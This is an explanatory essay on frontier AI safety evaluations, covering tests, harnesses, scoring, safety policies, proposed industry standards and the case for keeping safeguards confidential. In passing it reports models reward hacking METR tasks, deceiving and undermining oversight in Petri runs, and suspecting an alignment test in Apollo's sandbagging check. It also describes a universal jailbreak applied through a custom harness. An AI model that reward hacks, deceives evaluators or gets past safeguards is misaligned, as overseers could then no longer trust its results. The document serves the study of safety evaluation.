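# Shared technical standards for frontier AI safety evaluation: collective benefit and the copying of proprietary safeguards

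## What a safety evaluation consists of

A frontier AI safety evaluation is a structured test of an AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind run these tests during training, before a release and sometimes after it. They want to know whether a model could help someone do severe harm, whether it tends to act in unintended ways, and whether its safeguards work. A bad result can lead a company to add safeguards, limit who can use the model or postpone the release.

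People disagree about how much of this work companies should do jointly, and about whether common interfaces, test suites and evaluation protocols make the whole field safer. Some want developers to build tests together, because everybody gains from knowing which models are dangerous. Others want each company to keep its safeguards private, because a protection it paid to develop loses value once competitors can copy it and attackers can learn to defeat it. A third group distrusts any standard that the leading laboratories write, and its concern extends to an industry body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned in 2026, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

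### What developers test for

Evaluators typically give a model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Tests for dangerous capabilities measure what the model can do in fields where its help could cause mass harm. Developers' own policies most often cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

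Tests for unwanted tendencies check whether a model lies to its user, flatters them or works around restrictions. Petri, an open-source testing tool, uses one model as an "auditor" that plays out a scenario with the model under test, and another as a "judge" that scores the transcript. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) reports a run on 14 frontier models with 111 starting instructions, which drew out deception, attempts to undermine oversight and cooperation with human misuse. Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute has made it a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research.

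Safeguard tests examine the protections themselves. The tester sends requests that the model should refuse, or tries jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a protection), and counts how many succeed. One release can go through all three kinds of test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for the company's flagship model, has separate parts on jailbreaks, alignment and dangerous capabilities.

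Since September 2023, companies have tied such tests to written commitments called frontier safety policies. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, and METR counted nine common elements in them.

| Element | Policies that contain it (of 12) |
|---|---|
| Protections on deployed models | 12 |
| Accountability, such as outside or board oversight | 12 |
| Rules for updating the policy | 12 |
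| Security of model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Testing that draws out a model's full capability | 7 |

All twelve companies promise protections on deployed models, but only seven commit to testing a model's full capabilities. Magic and xAI set capability thresholds without that commitment and rely more heavily than most on benchmark scores. A threshold based on a score means little if the developer doesn't have to seek the model's best score. METR's counts cover only written commitments, though, and a company may well test more thoroughly than it has promised.

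### One test, part by part

A developer testing whether its model could help a novice make a biological weapon begins with a threat scenario, which sets out who might do harm, with what resources, and where a model would make the difference. In its scenario, OpenAI asks whether the model gives anyone with a basic relevant technical background meaningful help towards a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 already offered. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, divides the path from first idea to attack into six steps, so that testers can say which step a given task covers.

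Nobody can run the scenario itself, so testers write tasks that stand in for it. Many are exam questions about laboratory work. Others require the model to act. For example, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of a test in which GPT-6.2 Astra carried out a simulated laboratory workflow on three harmless stand-in organisms. Controlled studies with people come closest to the scenario. In these, one group works with the model and a comparison group has only ordinary resources such as internet search.

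Exam scores and controlled studies can lead to different conclusions. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the model a score of about 61% on the nonprofit's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), compared with 21.6% for human experts. But SecureBio and the research organisation RAND reviewed transcripts from a 2025 laboratory study with novices and found that language models frequently gave incorrect advice, according to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. The study predates GPT-6.2 Astra by about a year, so it does not contradict the newer score. It is still a reason to treat an exam score as a measure of knowledge and to be more cautious about treating it as a measure of how much a model helps users.

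A piece of software called the harness runs the model through the tasks. It supplies instructions, tools and memory, and records what happens. Its settings affect the score. In October 2026 OpenAI corrected a SecureBio result in the GPT-6 Astra card from 61.6% to 59.2%, because Astra had web search switched on during the test and the comparison models did not. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reported the correction.

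Testers then try to get the model's best performance, a step called elicitation. A model trained to refuse questions about pathogens will score badly on them even if it could answer them, and an attacker who got past the refusals could still get the answers. OpenAI therefore gave SecureBio several variants of GPT-6.2 Astra, all with the same underlying checkpoint (saved state of the model). One ran without the biology classifiers, which are separate models that read prompts or outputs and block harmful ones. A "railfree" variant had no biological safeguards, and others had the public product's full protections. OpenAI also suggested ways to get the most out of the model, while SecureBio kept control of the method.

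A grader turns the answers into scores. Multiple-choice answers need only a simple text comparison, but longer answers need a human expert or another model to grade them. The grader also needs a rule for refusals, and evaluators use different ones. SecureBio leaves refused questions out of the calculation. OpenAI, in one of its scores, counts every refusal as a correct answer in case safety training is hiding what the model knows.

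That rule matters most near the threshold for action, the capability level at which a developer has promised to act. On 30 October 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug development. It has the same weights (the parameters that determine how a model works) as GPT-6 Astra but refuses fewer questions. On a test of biological risk knowledge, Infobae reports, Rosalind refused 9.4% of the questions and Astra 29.2%. With no credit for refusals, Rosalind scored 78.3% and Astra 63.3%. Because the weights are identical, this 15-point gap comes from the safeguard and doesn't reflect a difference in knowledge. When OpenAI counted refusals as correct, Rosalind scored 85.0%, above the company's indicative threshold of 80% for "High" capability, whereas its score of 78.3% would have fallen just below it.

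No single score determines how a company classifies a model, however. Rosalind passed the High mark on three of four evaluations, and OpenAI kept the classification on that basis. In 2025 OpenAI treated its gpt-5-thinking model as High in biology as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it could meaningfully help a novice. Companies also set different thresholds, so the same result on the same test need not oblige two companies to do the same thing. In the policies that METR compared, Google DeepMind refers to attackers with low to medium resources, while the Emirati company G42 refers to a person with only introductory biology experience.

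OpenAI's policy forbids the release of a model that crosses the "High" threshold until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk, and for the next level, "Critical", it requires safeguards during development as well. A test can also expose a weak safeguard in time for the developer to fix it. One of SecureBio's tasks measures whether a model will help someone evade the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. With their classifiers off, earlier pre-release models had refused every such request, but the first variant of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1%. SecureBio reported this to OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused all of them. The variants with full production safeguards had refused these requests throughout.

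### Measuring instruments and protections

The tasks, harness, elicitation method and grader are measuring instruments that produce a score. Refusals, classifiers and access limits are the protections. The threat scenario and the threshold are a developer's judgements about which threats matter and how much risk to accept. Much of the dispute over shared standards depends on the difference between measurement and protection, because two companies can test their models on the same virology questions without sharing anything about their classifiers.

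This distinction is harder to maintain when a test measures a safeguard. BioTIER, a set of 542 prompts written by PhD-level specialists, measures safeguards without requiring the tester to know how they work. Its three tiers cover topics that SecureBio thinks developers should restrict, topics that should be available to verified researchers, and biology that should be open to everyone. The score reflects both refusals of hazardous prompts and answers to benign ones. SecureBio now repeats the test regularly because the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days (*Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance*, 2026). In early November 2026, the share of benign prompts that one Anthropic model answered jumped from about 37% to 57%.

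Red-teaming, in which experts attack a model interactively, probes the model more deeply than a list of exam questions does. A successful jailbreak measures the safeguard but also shows others how to defeat it. Testing a railfree variant, a version of the model with its protections removed, poses a related problem because the developer must give the evaluator access to an unprotected model. A company gives up much more by sharing either of these than by sharing exam questions.

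### Interface, test suite and protocol

A "shared standard" may mean an interface, a test suite or an evaluation protocol, and people who argue about standards do not always say which.

An interface is an agreed form in which the parts of a test fit together. One example is Inspect, an evaluation framework that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made open source in May 2024. The institute now develops it with Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that has also taken over Petri from Anthropic. Inspect's unit of work is a task, which combines a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The dataset holds the questions, each with a target answer or guidance for grading. In one sample from the institute's *Inspect* documentation, the question is how to store passwords securely, and the target is a strong hashing algorithm with salt.

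The solver produces the model's answer. The simplest solver sends the question to the model and collects the reply. A solver can also be an agent that reasons, runs a command, reads the result and repeats. In a hacking exercise from the documentation, the solver gives the model a command line and Python inside a sealed container, and the model has to find a hidden string of text within three attempts and 30 messages. The scorer then checks whether the submitted answer contains that string. Answers to the password question vary in wording, so the scorer uses a model to judge whether the reply matches the target. The grader is the model under test unless the tester names a different one.

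Because these parts are separate, a tester can change one and keep the rest. For example, a tester can run the same task on models from more than 20 providers by changing one setting. Inspect sets the structure of a test but doesn't determine which questions to ask or what score should cause alarm.

The UK AI Security Institute uses Inspect for many of its own evaluations. Its *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* reports that METR has built a cloud platform on top of Inspect, and that Apollo Research, another evaluation group, retired its in-house framework after a three-month trial of Inspect. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation uses the companion collection of over 200 ready-made tests, according to the maintainers' page on Manifund, a funding platform. All of these organisations test models that others built. *Apollo is adopting Inspect* explains that Apollo hesitated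 at first because it worried about the effort of moving and about losing control over high-level decisions. Apollo expects the benefit to grow if others adopt the framework too.

A test suite consists of the tasks run through an interface and the rules for grading the answers. One example is VCT, which SecureBio runs on models from different developers. It plots the scores on one chart beside the expert baseline, so a reader can compare an OpenAI model with an Anthropic one. SecureBio has since written a second version that is harder to pass by shortcuts.

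An evaluation protocol is the written procedure for a test. It specifies which version of the model to use, how many attempts to allow, which safeguards to leave on, how to count refusals and what to report. The web search that raised Astra's score and the two ways of scoring Rosalind were differences in protocol, so a common test suite would not have removed them.

AEF-1, a set of "minimum operating conditions" that several evaluation organisations have adopted voluntarily, is the nearest thing to a shared protocol. NPR says it includes a list of questions about the conditions of an evaluation and about conflicts of interest. Evaluators following AEF-1 are meant to be open about matters such as how much time they had. Under AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days; SecureBio disclosed that it had agreed on five for GPT-6 Astra and received four. AEF-1 covers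 evaluators' working conditions more than scoring, so it would not by itself make two companies' scores comparable.

### Kinds of safeguard, and which stay confidential

Refusal training changes the model so that it declines a harmful request or gives only a safe part of the answer. Classifiers work outside the model and can block an exchange regardless of what the model would have said. SecureBio argues for using both, because attackers may get past a classifier with a jailbreak and developers may switch classifiers off for trusted customers.

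Monitoring tracks patterns of use, often across many conversations, and lets a company close an account. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*.

Access limits determine who can use which version of a model. OpenAI offers GPT-Rosalind-6 only to organisations that can show a legitimate mission in the life sciences, a credible use and proper control over their users. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi describes a similar arrangement at Anthropic, where one underlying model has two names and the version called Mythos 5.2 has more permissive safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without any of these measures, so they all depend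 on keeping the weights secure.

Outsiders can see some of a developer's safeguards. Anyone with access to a model can observe its refusals, so SecureBio can run BioTIER on models from ten developers. Developers also have to publish their access rules in outline so that customers can apply. Companies usually keep the inner workings of their classifiers and monitoring confidential: the examples used to train a classifier, the score at which it blocks content, the patterns that flag an account, and any jailbreak that still works.

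Published policies only partly explain why developers keep safeguards confidential. In the passages that METR collected, Amazon commits to protecting its guardrails, along with its model weights, from unauthorised access because an intruder could otherwise remove or bypass them. Magic lists refusal training, monitoring and "other proprietary interventions", which it does not describe. Amazon's concern is with attackers, while Magic's word "proprietary" suggests a concern about competitors as well. These concerns do not always apply to the same information, since a detail that would help an attacker may have no commercial value and a technique that a rival would copy may be safe to publish.

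## The case for common tests and protocols

Under the main proposals for common standards, developers would agree on what to measure, how to measure it and what to report. The proposals don't cover the safeguards themselves, and no developer would have to publish how its classifiers work.

Supporters expect common tests and protocols to make results from different companies comparable and to keep companies from paying for the same work twice. A test that one lab designed might catch a danger that another had overlooked. They also expect common rules to remove the advantage a company gains by testing less than its rivals.

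### What supporters propose

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, an industry body that supervises American brokers under federal oversight. The new body would write assessment protocols and work with federal agencies and national laboratories to run tests related to national security. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the protocol had proved "effective and robust", models would have to pass it before deployment in the United States. Hassabis wants the body to revise the tests perhaps every quarter and eventually to write its own, which it would keep secret so that labs could not tune their models to them. His essay prompted the talks that led to SAFA, according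 to a CNN report that Rubio-Licht (2026) cites in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*.

On 21 September 2026, OpenAI made a related proposal in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, which calls for "common measurements and incident reporting protocols" across countries. Mint's *OpenAI seeks US-led framework for global frontier AI standards* reports that the company wants the United States to lead the work and warns that differing national rules could fragment evaluations. Countries that test AI and define incidents differently would struggle to compare risks. The proposed standards would not automatically create licences or compulsory reviews before release, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*. OpenAI does want compulsory testing in the United States, but through an act of Congress, as its policy chief Lehane (2026)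 wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*.

Governments have begun similar work. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, made up of public bodies from nine countries and the European Union, issued guidance for third-party evaluators in July 2026, the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document*. The leading companies also broadly agree on the direction. Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all want outsiders to test frontier models before release and want a body to set standards, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). These proposals concern protocols and test suites far more than interfaces.

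### Why published scores are hard to compare

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, measures capability rather than safety, but it is a useful example because several companies reported scores on it and described at least part of their methods. The essay *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, whose author also wrote OpenAI's critique of the benchmark, describes how those methods differed. Some of its details about Anthropic's and Google's methods are the author's inferences from incomplete documentation.

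| Model | Tasks used | Runs averaged | Tools and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 489 | – | Command line, file editor, planning tool |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 500 | 5 | No planning tool, reasoning off |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 500 | 25 | Reasoning on |
| o3-mini (OpenAI) | 477 | 4 | – |
| Gemini 3 (Google) | 500 | 10 | Command line, file tool, submit tool |

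Some of these differences matter more than others. Averaging 25 runs instead of five reduces random error without changing the expected score, but leaving out tasks can change it. Suppose a model solves 400 tasks and fails all 23 that OpenAI's version omits. It scores 80.0% on the full set and 83.9% on the shorter one, a gap of almost four points caused only by the choice of tasks. Changes to tools or reasoning can also shift the score, by amounts that are hard to predict.

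The harness can matter far more than that. ARC-AGI-3 is another benchmark that measures capability rather than any particular danger, using interactive environments that people can solve. On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% on a harness that used context-management features designed by OpenAI, which control which parts of a long task stay in the model's context as it works. The foundation treats the lower score as the fair comparison with other companies' models.

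OpenAI had described a similar effect in May. *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company's GPT-5.5 model did better on simulated cyberattacks when the harness used compaction, a method of preserving the relevant parts of a long interaction. Tests without compaction would have understated the model's abilities.

A common protocol therefore can't just name one harness, because the right choice depends on the claim the tester wants to support. A tester comparing two models needs to use the same tasks, scoring and budget for both, with either the same harness or a small set of harnesses chosen in advance. To show what a capable user could get out of a model, the tester needs the strongest credible setup for that model. A developer deciding whether a model is dangerous should care more about the strongest setup, since an attacker can build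 a better harness too. As a compromise, *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that a third party run both a standard setup and the company's own, and publish both results.

A protocol would also have to account for the budget testers give a model. When the UK AI Security Institute raised the budget in one of its cyberattack tests from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. OpenAI recommends that testers describe such a result as a lower bound. It also suggests reporting the expected cost per success when attempts can be repeated. If each attempt cost $100 and one in twenty worked, a success would cost $2,000 on average. A reader who saw only the 5% success rate might wrongly conclude that the model posed little threat.

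Rules for scoring can matter as much as the setup. METR's time horizon is the length of the tasks a model can complete with a given reliability, usually 50%, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. In June 2026 METR put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated. The highest figure is more than 20 times the lowest, though METR did not regard these figures as robust.

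Cheating here means reward hacking, where a model earns credit through a shortcut instead of doing the task. METR had the same problem with GPT-5.4, whose horizon appeared to be roughly 13 hours until human reviewers found that the model had hacked some of the tasks it seemed to have solved. Counting only the legitimate successes lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. A standard that fixed only the tasks, the harness and the budget would not have closed either gap. It would also have to define cheating, require someone to read the transcripts, and state whether a run with cheating counts as a success, counts as a failure or is excluded.

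METR's work also shows how a stable procedure helps. METR uses the same tasks, scoring and small set of harnesses for all models in a batch. When it expanded its task suite and moved to Inspect, it announced the change and retested models under the new setup, so that readers would not mistake the effects of the change for progress in the models.

### Shared work and blind spots

A company that designs a good biology test has to pay specialists to write the tasks, check the answers and find out how novices perform. Rivals that start from nothing face much the same costs. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, gives avoiding redundant work as one reason to exchange evaluation measures and safety methods. He adds that shared computing power would let smaller labs run tests they could not otherwise afford. Felstead, a lawyer arguing for cooperation,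 does not measure the savings.

Common standards could also let one organisation rely on another's tests. OpenAI helped found the Appia Foundation, which plans to turn international standards into practical criteria for assessing AI systems. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* argues that this would produce "clearer and more reusable evidence" when different organisations supply the model, the infrastructure and the application. A company that builds software on someone else's model could then use the developer's evidence instead of repeating every test. To do so, it would need to know which version the developer tested and which safeguards were on, since its own product might use a different version or different safeguards.

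The argument from blind spots is easier to support with evidence. A lab tests for the dangers it has thought of, and it may not notice a gap in its own methods. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI gave this as a reason for using outside testers. SecureBio, for example, found that an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused to help evade DNA screening. Competitors can also serve as outside testers, as OpenAI and Anthropic did when they tested each other's public models in 2025. In September 2026 Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI develops the Grok models, called for the leading American labs and three or four Chinese ones to test each other's models before release.

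But these examples support having several testers with different methods rather than one common test. SecureBio found the DNA-screening problem with its own task. If every company relied on a single suite, they would all miss whatever its designers had missed and have no other results to compare. Felstead makes the more careful claim that joint testing avoids blind spots "unique to individual labs". It would not remove those that all the labs share.

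Saving money therefore conflicts with catching more dangers, at least if a standard means one set of questions. A common protocol largely avoids this conflict. Several organisations could each write their own tests of biological risk and keep the tasks private, but still report attempts, refusals and safeguards in the same way. This would make it easier to find out why their results disagreed.

### The advantage of testing less

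Thorough testing takes staff, computing power and time, and a company that does less of it can release a model sooner. In 2019 Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield described the resulting "race to the bottom on safety" in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* and called it a collective action problem. In a passage that Felstead quotes, they explained that all would gain from cooperation, but "each agent believes it is in their interest to defect rather than cooperate." Companies that adopt the same minimum tests can each take the time to run them without falling behind the others.

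OpenAI now makes this argument from its own experience. It paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 to work on safety and security, and in a post of 30 November it cited the competitive disadvantage as a reason for common standards, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused without knowing whether other labs applied comparable standards. OpenAI has an obvious interest in binding its rivals to precautions it has already taken, but the argument would hold for any company in that position, including a smaller one that wanted to test longer than OpenAI does.

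A common test would also make a joint response possible. Felstead describes a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities. Other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models until the first has investigated and taken precautions. The scheme depends on a failure meaning the same thing at each company. It also carries a legal risk, because American courts usually condemn agreements between competitors to restrict output without weighing their benefits. The courts do weigh the benefits of standards organisations' work against its harm to competition, so an agreement on how to test is probably legally safer for companies than an agreement to pause work.

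Agreeing on a test doesn't force companies to act on the results. A company that ignored a bad score would keep most of the advantage of not testing at all. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools." She includes in those tools measurement standards and a duty to fix the problems that testers find.

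### Policies that depend on a competitor's safeguards

Several companies have already made their precautions depend on what their rivals do. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) examined these provisions in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research nonprofit. They found that at least six of the thirteen organisations that had published a safety policy by October 2025 took competitors' models into account, explicitly or by implication. The six were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

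OpenAI's April 2025 version was the most specific. If another developer released a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could lower its own requirements in that field. It would first have to rigorously confirm that this had happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to announce the change, to stay "more protective than the other AI developer", and to share information to support that claim.

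Anthropic's policy of May 2025 allowed a similar reduction on the grounds that its own contribution to the risk would be small. The company promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind's policy of September 2025 allowed weaker security for a model whose capabilities did not differ meaningfully from those of less secure public models. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon were vaguer, considering how much their models added to the tools already available, which might include a competitor's model.

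These clauses are based on marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to a given baseline. If attackers can already use an equally capable model with few protections, strict safeguards on a second model may only send them to the first. But a company that wants to rely on this reasoning has to show three things, and Williams and colleagues find each one difficult to show.

The company has to know that the competitor's model has crossed the capability threshold, but companies have trouble judging even their own models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections before it had determined whether the model required them. For a competitor's model, a company may have only the published scores, which have the comparison problems described above.

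The company must also know that the competitor's safeguards are weaker. Developers keep some safeguards confidential, and a model's behaviour does not reveal them all. Different techniques can give equal protection, so a list of methods would not show whose safeguards are weaker. A company that overestimates a rival's model or underestimates its safeguards will see a reason to weaken its own.

Finally, the company must show that lower safeguards would not meaningfully raise the total risk. For misuse, it must show that attackers know about the competitor's model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using the two together. Williams and colleagues think the last condition is unlikely to hold, because attackers could combine the models' different strengths. Accidents such as harmful medical advice become more common as more people use poorly protected models. If each of two models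 had an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escaped would be 1.99%, almost double the chance for a single model.

Common tests would help with the first two judgements. A standard capability test would show whether two models were close in ability, and a standard safeguard test could measure how much effort it takes to break each company's protections without revealing how they work. The protocol would have to specify the attacker's effort. For example, expert testers at the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a single pattern that worked across all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied. They built a custom harness that kept applying the pattern when the model's safeguards blocked a request. A test with simple prompts would not have measured resistance to that kind of attack. Without an agreed scale, outsiders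 also have almost no way to check OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than a competitor.

However, better measurement could also let a company invoke its clause with more confidence by proving that a rival's safeguards are weaker. Williams and colleagues warn that even perfect comparisons could erode safety, because the least careful developer might set the level for everyone or many small reductions might add up unnoticed. Shared measurement prevents unjustified reductions, but companies would also need a shared minimum to keep justified ones from accumulating.

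### Whether the science is ready to standardise

Critics can object that evaluation methods are too immature to standardise. NPR reports many open questions about the state of evaluation science, and companies would find it hard to abandon a poor test once their policies and customers depended on it. Apollo Research's test of GPT-5.5, for example, gives this objection some force. Apollo checked whether the model would deliberately underperform if it understood that a high score might lead OpenAI to block its release. The model answered almost every question correctly, but in 52% of the samples Apollo found moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none in the comparison condition. A standard that recorded only the answers would have missed this reason to doubt the result.

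A recent proposal for a common capability measure has similar problems. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Its logarithm is the average negative log probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next, so a lower number means better prediction. OpenAI put GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). A later model, at about 0.76, began to solve open mathematics problems that the company had set.

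Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based partly on this measure, and not to cross them until they can monitor their models better. He acknowledges that companies use different evaluation texts and training data, and that step-by-step reasoning makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity. Two companies could therefore publish the same perplexity for models of quite different ability. InfoCom notes that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's numbers because OpenAI took its texts from its own internal code.

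Supporters reasonably reply that developers can agree on how to report a test without first agreeing on the test itself, or on which biology questions are best. OpenAI proposes that a report on a frontier model state the claim under test, the kind of tasks, and the exact system, including its tools, harness and safeguards. Under the proposal, the report should also give the budget, explain how the evaluators drew out the model's best performance, and describe their checks for cheating, refusals, contamination and signs that the model recognised the test. Readers of such reports would see that Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores came from different harnesses, or that two companies had counted refusals differently.

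The same approach can work for reporting incidents. In September 2026 OpenAI published a format for disclosing cases in which its models behaved in unintended ways, and used it to report six new ones. The company hopes this will be "a first step" towards industry standards, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. It plans to develop more objective criteria for what to disclose with other developers, researchers and regulators.

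Standards can also change as the methods improve. Hassabis would make his protocol compulsory only after it had worked in voluntary use. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* cites Euro NCAP, which has published crash-test ratings for cars since 1997. Euro NCAP has revised its tests many times, documents the changes and marks ratings from different periods as not comparable. AI evaluators could similarly number the versions of their protocols and retest older models after a major revision, as METR did.

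A reporting format is not enough on its own. The published details of the SWE-bench tests let a reader discover that the scores were not comparable, but somebody would have to run the models again to produce comparable scores. The format would also have to omit some details, such as working jailbreaks, and OpenAI makes its own list of disclosures subject to security and confidentiality.

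## The case for keeping safeguards private

A company can report its tests in a standard format and still keep its classifiers and monitoring rules confidential. Four arguments support that secrecy. A company will invest less in safeguards if it can't keep the advantage they give it. Attackers can defeat a protection more easily if they know how it works. Some test material is dangerous in itself. A rival that gets protections for free may release a dangerous model sooner.

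Companies keep safeguards private more often than anyone defends the practice in public. Politicians and academics have defended AI companies' trade secrets in general, while the companies usually cite security or proprietary methods only briefly. The most detailed list of commercial motives is in a critical 2025 essay, *On closed-door AI safety research*, which calls keeping safety work inside labs "safety hoarding" and describes its own account as partly speculative.

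### Investment in safeguards

One argument for keeping safeguards private is that companies will spend less on new ones if they expect competitors to copy them. A good safeguard takes scarce researchers, specialist data and computing power. A company recovers that cost if the safeguard sets its product apart, but it loses this advantage if competitors can learn how the safeguard works and match it for less.

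Representative Darrell Issa came close to this argument while chairing a hearing on AI trade secrets on 7 May 2025, recorded in the House Judiciary Committee's *Protecting Our Edge* (2025). He said that forcing companies to disclose trade secrets or proprietary data sets would have "a chilling effect on innovation" and help foreign adversaries. Christopher Mohr, who heads a software trade association, added that the most valuable part of a technology may be working out how it functions. Both men were talking about AI products in general, so their reasoning applies to safeguards only if a safeguard earns money as a better model does.

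*On closed-door AI safety research* gives some reasons to think safety research can be a commercial advantage. Corporate customers want reliable products, so a company could profit from being "the only safe lab". Research that stops a model from reward hacking also makes the model more useful. If the law becomes stricter, a lab that already complies could gain customers while its competitors catch up.

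The essay also cites an interview study of self-driving car companies by Sandhaus and colleagues (April 2025). The interviewees saw safety knowledge as a competitive advantage, which made their companies reluctant to share crash data. "The data is the new gold," one of them said. They also worried that shared data would reveal how their companies built their machine-learning systems.

A reader who commented on the essay argued that businesses care about failures that disrupt their own work, but have little reason to pay more for a supplier whose models are slightly less likely to cause a global catastrophe. Each business would bear only a tiny share of the harm from one. The author replied that the two kinds of failure overlap. For example, a model that diverts computing power to unauthorised tasks costs the customer money and may be a sign of more serious failures to come.

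The argument is therefore convincing for safeguards with that kind of overlap. It is weaker for a classifier that blocks questions about pathogens, because such a classifier mainly protects people who are not customers and sometimes refuses a customer's legitimate question. A company builds one because of the law, its reputation or its own convictions, and most of those reasons remain even if a competitor copies it.

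### Details that help attackers

The security argument for keeping safeguards private would apply even if only one company made frontier models. An attacker who knows a classifier's training examples, or the score at which it blocks an answer, can more quickly find requests that get past it. If the attacker can use this knowledge faster than the company can repair the weakness, disclosure makes the safeguard less effective.

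Even critics of secrecy accept part of this case. *On closed-door AI safety research* says labs should not publish the details of successful jailbreaks on capable models already in public use.

At the House Judiciary Committee hearing, John Villasenor, a professor of engineering and law at the University of California, Los Angeles, applied the argument to confidential disclosure. An executive order of October 2023, since revoked, would have required some AI companies to tell the government how they protected their model weights. Villasenor said that a database of these filings would become "essentially a target list for cyber espionage", and he expected hackers to break into it. Issa was similarly sceptical of protective orders, calling a court's instruction to keep evidence confidential "just a promise" by the parties.

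Villasenor's concern applies most strongly to publishing a detailed account of the defences around a company's weights, because a thief could use it to plan the theft. It applies much less to disclosing that a company uses biology classifiers, since users can already see what the model refuses. How long secrecy delays a determined attacker is a separate, empirical question.

### Hazardous test material

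A biology test can show whether a model would help someone make a weapon only if its questions are specific and its answers are correct. Those qualities also make the test useful to someone who wants to cause harm, and it cannot be withdrawn once published. This is a reason to keep the test secret even when its author has no commercial interest in it.

Some parts of a test are more dangerous to disclose than others. A question may reveal which step of a process experts consider difficult. The answer key supplies the solution, and guidance for grading long answers can reveal even more because it lists what a correct answer must include. Transcripts may be the most dangerous part, because a model tested without its safeguards may write out what they would normally block.

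Regulators may need to see evaluation material that could be dangerous to publish. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is a voluntary code that developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) can use to show that they comply with EU law. Signatories send the EU's AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, along with any transcript that materially affects their understanding of a risk. The samples help officials interpret a score for themselves, but publishing samples from a biological weapons test could be dangerous.

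Much test material is harmless or already public. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the state's law on frontier AI, excludes a model's output from its definition of catastrophic risk if people can find substantially the same information from a source other than an AI model of this kind. Test authors could use the same rule and publish questions whose answers are in ordinary textbooks. They would still need some caution, since scattered facts can be more useful when collected.

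*On closed-door AI safety research* mentions another possible hazard. Public descriptions of AI systems misbehaving could enter training data and make later models more likely to misbehave. The researcher Alex Turner calls this effect "self-fulfilling misalignment", but he doubts that self-censorship would make much difference among the trillions of other tokens in the data.

### A rival that skips the work

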